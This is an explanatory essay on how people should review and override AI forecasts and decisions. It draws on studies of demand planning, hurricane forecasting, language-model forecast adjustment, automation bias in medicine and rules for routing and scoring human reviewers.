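If one of the reviewer's two clues is new to the AI, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.222. The reviewer counts the shared clue twice, but the new clue lowers the variance by more than the double counting raises it. If neither clue is new, the variance rises to 0.278, and the company would do better to use the AI's forecast unchanged.

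In all three cases the reviewed forecast is much better than the reviewer's own, which has a variance of 0.5. A company that compared reviewed forecasts only with unaided human forecasts would therefore think the review was working, even when the reviewer was making the AI's forecasts worse.

Seeing an AI forecast can also make a reviewer who neglects correlation less accurate. If the reviewer has four clues and the AI has only two of the same four, the reviewer's variance is 0.25 without the AI and 0.278 with it. In this model, the AI forecast can reduce the reviewer's accuracy only if the reviewer already has more than half of the AI's clues.

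The same formula shows how much new information a reviewer needs. If the AI has *a* clues, the reviewer has *r*, and they share *s*, then

variance after review = (*a* + *r* + 2*s*) / (*a* + *r*)²

This is lower than the AI's own variance of 1/*a* when

*s* < (*r*/2) × (1 + *r*/*a*)

In the example, the limit is 1.5 clues, so the reviewer and the AI can share one clue but not two. When the AI has far more clues than the reviewer, the limit approaches half of the reviewer's clues, so roughly at least half of what the reviewer knows has to be new to the AI.

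Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI systems improve, the AI alone will eventually outperform the AI with a human reviewer, unless people learn to combine the two opinions better. They assume that a better system draws more clues at random from the same pool. The overlap λ then stays about the same while the AI's total grows, so the AI acquires more of the reviewer's clues. But under the condition above, the reviewer continues to help if at least half of the reviewer's clues are ones the AI can never obtain, though less as the AI gathers other clues.

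The model fits the European retailer's results well. The planners and the AI system both had information about weather and discounts, but the AI system often lacked information about local events. The planners may have done even more harm than the model predicts, because a reviewer who averages two opinions ends up between them, while a planner who adds the full effect of a discount to a forecast that already includes it can end up far above both. The model explains the results from Revilla and colleagues less directly, because they did not measure how much of the forecasters' information the AI also had.

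Double counting can be more serious when a decision depends on passing a threshold. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One positive flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. But if both flags came from the same features of the same X-ray, the chance could still be close to 6.5%, and a doctor who believed it was 83.1% would greatly overestimate the risk.

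Before changing an AI forecast, a planner should check whether the model already has the relevant information. A promotion that will raise sales is a reason to raise the forecast only if the model leaves out the promotion or underestimates its effect. Planners can't check this unless they know what information the model uses.

A company could also use software to set the weight given to the planner's judgment. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* tested a method called Human-Guided Learning, in which an algorithm learns how to weight human judgment against the model's predictions. The method was more accurate than ordinary judgmental adjustment in a laboratory experiment combined with a field study. Learned weights can partly account for overlap between the planner's judgment and the model's predictions even if nobody has measured it, because a planner who mostly repeats the model's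 predictions will have added little accuracy in the past.

### Hurricane forecasts in 2026

Weather forecasters have far more training and feedback than most demand planners, but an AI model now beats them at predicting storm paths, one of their most important tasks. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reported in September that Google DeepMind's model had predicted that season's storm paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, and more accurately than any other publicly available model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models also beat the official forecasts at almost every time horizon in the 2025 Atlantic season.

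The center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), but the model is one source among several. Local 10 describes the center's forecasters as relying most on blends of physics-based models, corrected for their usual biases. The official forecast is therefore not simply DeepMind's forecast with human adjustments.

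The comparison therefore shows only that experts who could see the AI model's forecast, along with other models and their own knowledge, produced a less accurate forecast than the AI model alone. They may have given too much weight to weaker models that added little new information. The comparison does not measure how well forecasters override the AI model. To find out whether their changes help, the center would have to start from DeepMind's forecast and record each change.

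In October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Overriding DeepMind's model to match the conventional ones would have made the early forecast worse. This was only one storm, though, and Lowry (2026) cautions in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that AI hurricane models differ from one another. DeepMind's record is therefore a reason to hesitate only before overriding DeepMind's own model.

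### Language models that adjust forecasts

Language models can read and search for the kind of context that demand planners might see as their advantage over numerical models, such as a customer's email or a news report. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026, AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about future events. One agent read election results in Amharic to answer a tournament question. De Neufville, who works with the company that built that agent, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The agents can still be overconfident, make mistakes with probability and fail to read some web pages.

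In two papers from 2026, language models do the planner's job of adjusting a statistical forecast. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent at the travel company Trip.com on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, produced the initial forecast from past sales. The agent then looked up holidays and past events and revised the forecast, while the software kept the original and logged every change.

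TimesFM forecast that sales would stay at their pre-holiday level over the Spring Festival in February 2026, but they fell sharply. The agent lowered the forecast using sales around the same festival in earlier years, and the MAPE fell from 263% to 33%. The percentages exaggerate the gain because holiday sales were low, but the mean absolute error also fell by 88%. Much of the improvement came from accounting for a holiday that TimesFM had no information about. Prophet, an older forecasting program, had holiday information but still had a MAPE of 156%, because it applied much the same holiday effect throughout and failed to predict how far sales would fall. The agent therefore did more than supply the missing dates, though this case study covered only one route. Liao and colleagues also expect some revisions to make forecasts worse, so once the sales figures arrive, the agent records how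 it should have revised the forecasts.

In *JudgeCast*, Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026) ran a broader test on five sets of electricity prices, one of electricity demand and one of shop sales. The forecasting model Chronos-2 produced the system forecasts from past values alone. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then judged whether factors such as the weather or a promotion would push each forecast up or down, and how strongly, before choosing a numerical adjustment. Once the outcome was known, the language model generated four alternative judgments and tested which would have led to the best adjustment. It saved the best judgment for future use only if the adjusted forecast was more accurate than the original.

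The adjusted forecasts were more accurate than Chronos-2's on all seven datasets. For shop sales, the mean squared error fell by 29% and the mean absolute error by 9%, which suggests that the adjustments reduced large errors the most. Compared with the strongest competing methods, the average reductions were 16.7% in mean squared error and 6.5% in mean absolute error. Chronos-2 can also use information such as weather and promotions, but it received none in this comparison. The results therefore show that the language model made good use of the extra information, but not that it used it better than Chronos-2 would have.

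In the same paper, accuracy depended heavily on how the language model was used. Several competing methods had a language model produce the forecast directly, and most did far worse than leaving Chronos-2's forecast alone. On electricity demand, the mean squared error of one such method, MemCast, was about 17 times that of Chronos-2. JudgeCast's adjustments can also fail to improve the original forecast, even when it chooses among several alternatives after seeing the outcome. When an adjustment helps, the reasoning behind it may still be wrong. On a rainy day with a promotion, a model could overestimate the effects of both and still arrive at the right total because the errors cancel.

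If a language model has already adjusted a forecast for a holiday, a planner who adjusts for it again will count the holiday twice. Planners can no longer assume that they have information the AI system lacks when it comes from a public holiday calendar, a published promotion plan or a news story. If a customer cancels an order by phone, the system won't have that information until somebody records it where the system can find it.

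## How to organise human review of AI decisions

Some lessons from forecasting apply to human review of AI decisions, but others need changing. A planner who adjusts a sales forecast for a holiday it already includes will see the mistake when the sales figures arrive. People who review AI decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or call a patient back for tests, may never learn whether an override was right. Some of the errors they deal with can also do far more harm than others, and organisations often want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy.

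### From forecasts to decisions

When a reviewer overrides an AI system's decision on a loan, the lender can score the override only if it turned a refusal into a loan, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Judging reviewers by the default rate on the loans they approve doesn't solve this problem, because a reviewer can lower that rate by refusing many people who would have repaid. The lender should still store the system's decision and the reviewer's, as forecasters store both forecasts, but it needs another way to find out which was right when the reviewer refuses a loan.

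A reviewer also can't partly change a yes-or-no decision, so damping is possible only when the reviewer is adjusting a probability. A large forecast adjustment can be a sign that the planner has good information, but reversals don't differ in size, so an organisation has to ask its reviewers directly what they know.

Forecast errors also vary in how much harm they do, but the differences can be much wider in medicine, where a needless scan may take up an afternoon and a missed tumour may be fatal. Counting correct decisions is a poor way to judge reviewers in such cases.

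Review also makes a person responsible for the decision and gives those affected someone to appeal to. Accuracy figures can show how much accuracy is lost through review, but not how much these benefits are worth. Appeals can also make decisions more accurate. An applicant who explains that a recorded debt belongs to somebody with the same name gives the reviewer information the model lacks, which is the best reason to override a forecast.

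### When a reversal pays

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer reverses 80 decisions, 30 that were wrong and 50 that were right. The table gives each needless reversal a penalty of 1.

| | AI alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 900 | 880 |
| AI errors left in place | 100 | 70 |
| Needless reversals | 0 | 50 |
| Total cost if a missed error costs 1 | 100 | 120 |
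| Total cost if a missed error costs 9 | 900 | 680 |

The review lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%, so it does net harm if all errors are equally serious. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a needless reversal, the review prevents net harm equal to 220 needless reversals (30 × 9 − 50). To be worthwhile, the review must then take time worth less than 0.22 of a needless reversal per case. Ignoring time, the review breaks even when a missed error does 50/30, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a needless reversal.

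The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *c* the cost of a missed error relative to a needless reversal. Leaving the decision alone has an expected cost of *pc*, and reversing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Reversing is cheaper when

*p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If keeping a wrong AI decision is as harmful as reversing a correct one, the reviewer should reverse only when the AI is more likely wrong than right. If keeping a wrong decision is nine times as harmful, a 10% chance that the AI is wrong is enough to reverse.

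The value of *c* usually depends on which way the AI decided. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should reverse an all-clear when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 10%. Reversing a positive result risks missing a disease, so *c* becomes 1/9 and the doctor needs to be more than 90% sure that the result is wrong. The AI system should itself flag every patient whose chance of disease exceeds 10%, so that doctors can concentrate on information the system lacks.

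Reviewers may also overestimate *p*. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true with the help of an AI system's estimate. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated definitely false and 16% of those they rated definitely true. Similarly overconfident reviewers could feel certain that an AI decision was wrong and still fall short of the 90% threshold.

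### How well reviewers catch errors

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than people working without AI.

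AI systems have improved a great deal since those experiments, so human involvement now makes results worse on more tasks. In a 2026 article in *JAMA*, reported by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that when AI is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct it will probably make its results worse. Co-author Vinod Khosla is a venture investor. The four extrapolate from average results, and a review process that selected cases carefully might do better than average.

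Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one reason reviewers miss errors. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

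In a trial published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

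The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so a physician who realised this could have scored 100% by reversing them all. The sound and the picture on the screen in that block also came from different recordings, which was a further clue. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that they had noticed the system becoming less reliable, and only 18 did even when the researchers asked directly about changes.

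Half the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This didn't improve accuracy overall, although many people recommend it as a defence against automation bias. In the last block, the physicians who classified first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so on balance they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

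The trial covered one narrow task in a laboratory, and the AI's accuracy always fell in the same order. A system that is always wrong is also unusual, but its failure should be easier to notice than a subtle one, so the low detection rate is more worrying.

Clinicians can also trust AI too little. Ten of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described over-reliance or related biases, while others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing a few errors. Simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

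The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, detect malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). After an amendment in July 2026, these obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

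### Choosing which cases get a human

Agarwal and colleagues offer a way to decide which cases a person should handle. Suppose an AI system gives a statement an 80% chance of being true. If its probabilities are calibrated, 80% of statements with that score are true, so accepting the AI's answer will be right 80% of the time. A person should decide these cases if people who see the score are right more often than that, and the AI should decide them if people are right less often.

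To measure how often people were right, the researchers collected about 45,000 judgments from 1,501 participants, who could search the web, unlike the AI system, GPT-4o. Participants did better than the AI only when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33% and 69%. When it put the chance at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they gave too much weight to their own opinions and would have done better to accept the AI's answer. The researchers then tested several arrangements on new participants.

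| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI advice | 68.9% |
| People, with AI advice on every case | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without advice | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with advice | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with having people decide every case with its advice. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. An organisation that requires a human decision in every case for the sake of accountability would give up both benefits.

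The AI's advice made almost no difference on the cases it was unsure about, so an organisation could withhold it there, which would stop reviewers from copying the AI. The physicians who had to answer first, by contrast, still saw the AI's answer before giving their final one.

The fact-checkers relied on the AI too little, while the physicians made errors by following it. This may be partly because the fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability for each statement, while the physicians saw only "normal" or "abnormal" and a validation figure that was no longer true.

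The gain from human review may not last. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. People would receive far fewer cases than before, though still a substantial share. Accuracy would be only negligibly higher than if the AI decided every case. The estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

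If people review only the uncertain cases, nobody sees the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. A malfunctioning system may still report high confidence, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the automated decisions. For example, if the AI is normally right in 95% of these decisions and a fault reduces that to 80%, a sample of 100 would contain about 20 errors instead of about five. One doctor seeing a few patients could easily miss that change. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor results across many patients instead of relying on individual physicians to detect faults.

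### What reviewers see and write down

Extra information can make a reviewer's judgment worse. In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019) told management students that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. The students then forecast sales for 12 products. They could see the result of one earlier promotion and up to four written reasons why the next might do well or badly, such as a failure to sign a celebrity. The reasons had no effect on the simulated sales.

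The safest estimate was 50% every time, but the 112 students in the analysis gave a median of 30%. They raised their estimates when the earlier promotion had done well and when there were more favourable reasons than unfavourable ones. In a second experiment, with 30 executives, the earlier promotion and the written reasons each influenced estimates when shown on its own. Some participants may have thought that entering 50% every time would look lazy, though people in real review meetings may feel the same pressure.

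The researchers suggest that forecasting software should filter information before people see it, but they didn't test this. They cite a laboratory study in which software improved forecasts by finding similar past promotions and showing their average effect. Similarly, a loan reviewer might see the repayment record of comparable applicants before any personal details. Filtering could hide a detail that is usually irrelevant but may occasionally be the one fact the AI has missed. Putting such details on a second screen would be safer than deleting them.

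Reviewers should record why they override the AI. *Against Your Better Judgment* (2007), for which Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, recommends that organisations require written justifications. In the survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin compared companies' habits with established principles of good forecasting, but didn't measure how much written reasons improve accuracy.

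A useful reason for overriding the AI states a fact, where it came from and why the AI didn't have it. For example, somebody else can check "The employer confirmed by phone today that the applicant's job has ended", but not "The applicant seems unreliable". This is especially valuable when the lender will never know the outcome, because it can still establish whether the fact was true. If the same kind of fact keeps appearing, the organisation can add it to the AI's inputs.

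If reviewers must give a written reason only when they override the AI, agreeing with it becomes easier than overriding it, which could strengthen automation bias. Asking them to also explain a random sample of their agreements would reduce the incentive to agree.

### Supervisors and track records

A supervisor can decide whether an override should stand, but supervisors also make mistakes. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, ran two experiments in which a planner could revise an AI forecast and a supervisor chose which version to use. In the first, supervisors were too optimistic about the adjustments, even though the researchers had told them how often adjustments improved forecasts overall.

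In the second experiment, the researchers broke the record down by the direction and size of the adjustment. Supervisors used a more detailed record more often when the chances of improvement differed widely between types of adjustment. A lender could likewise keep separate records of refusals that reviewers changed to approvals and approvals that they changed to refusals. But using the record more often doesn't guarantee better decisions, and a more detailed record has fewer cases in each category, which makes the success rates less certain. If 30 of a reviewer's 80 reversals were right, the success rate is 37.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 20 reversals, the margin would be about 21 points.

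A supervisor who reads the same file as the reviewer doesn't provide an independent second opinion, and treating their agreement as independent evidence would be correlation neglect. In a related rule for certain biometric identifications, the EU AI Act requires two people, with some exceptions, to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* points out that one person countersigning another's confirmation would not be enough.

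### Scoring the reviewers

The reviewer in the worked example reversed 80 decisions and let 70 errors through. An organisation that scored only the reversals would never find those 70 errors, so it has to check some of the decisions that reviewers accepted. Where outcomes are available, it can calculate a score by multiplying the number of errors corrected by *c* and subtracting the number of needless reversals. In the example, the reviewer corrected 30 errors and made 50 needless reversals, so with *c* at 9 the score is 9 × 30 − 50 = 220.

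Where outcomes are missing, independent experts can assess a random sample of cases without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided. This measures agreement with the experts, who may miss the same things as the reviewer. A lender could get better evidence by granting a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse and seeing who repays, though it would lose money on some of them. As in the radiology and heart-sound experiments, organisations can also add unannounced test cases where they know the AI's answer is wrong, provided that nobody acts on the result.

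The hospital then needs a benchmark for the score. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In their trial, the physicians failed the first standard when the AI was 90% accurate. Once the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI alone but worse than physicians working without it, so they met the first standard and failed the second. A hospital that checked only one standard would have missed one of these problems. If the AI alone does better than the two together, the hospital should send fewer cases to reviewers. If physicians alone do better, it should stop showing them the AI's advice.
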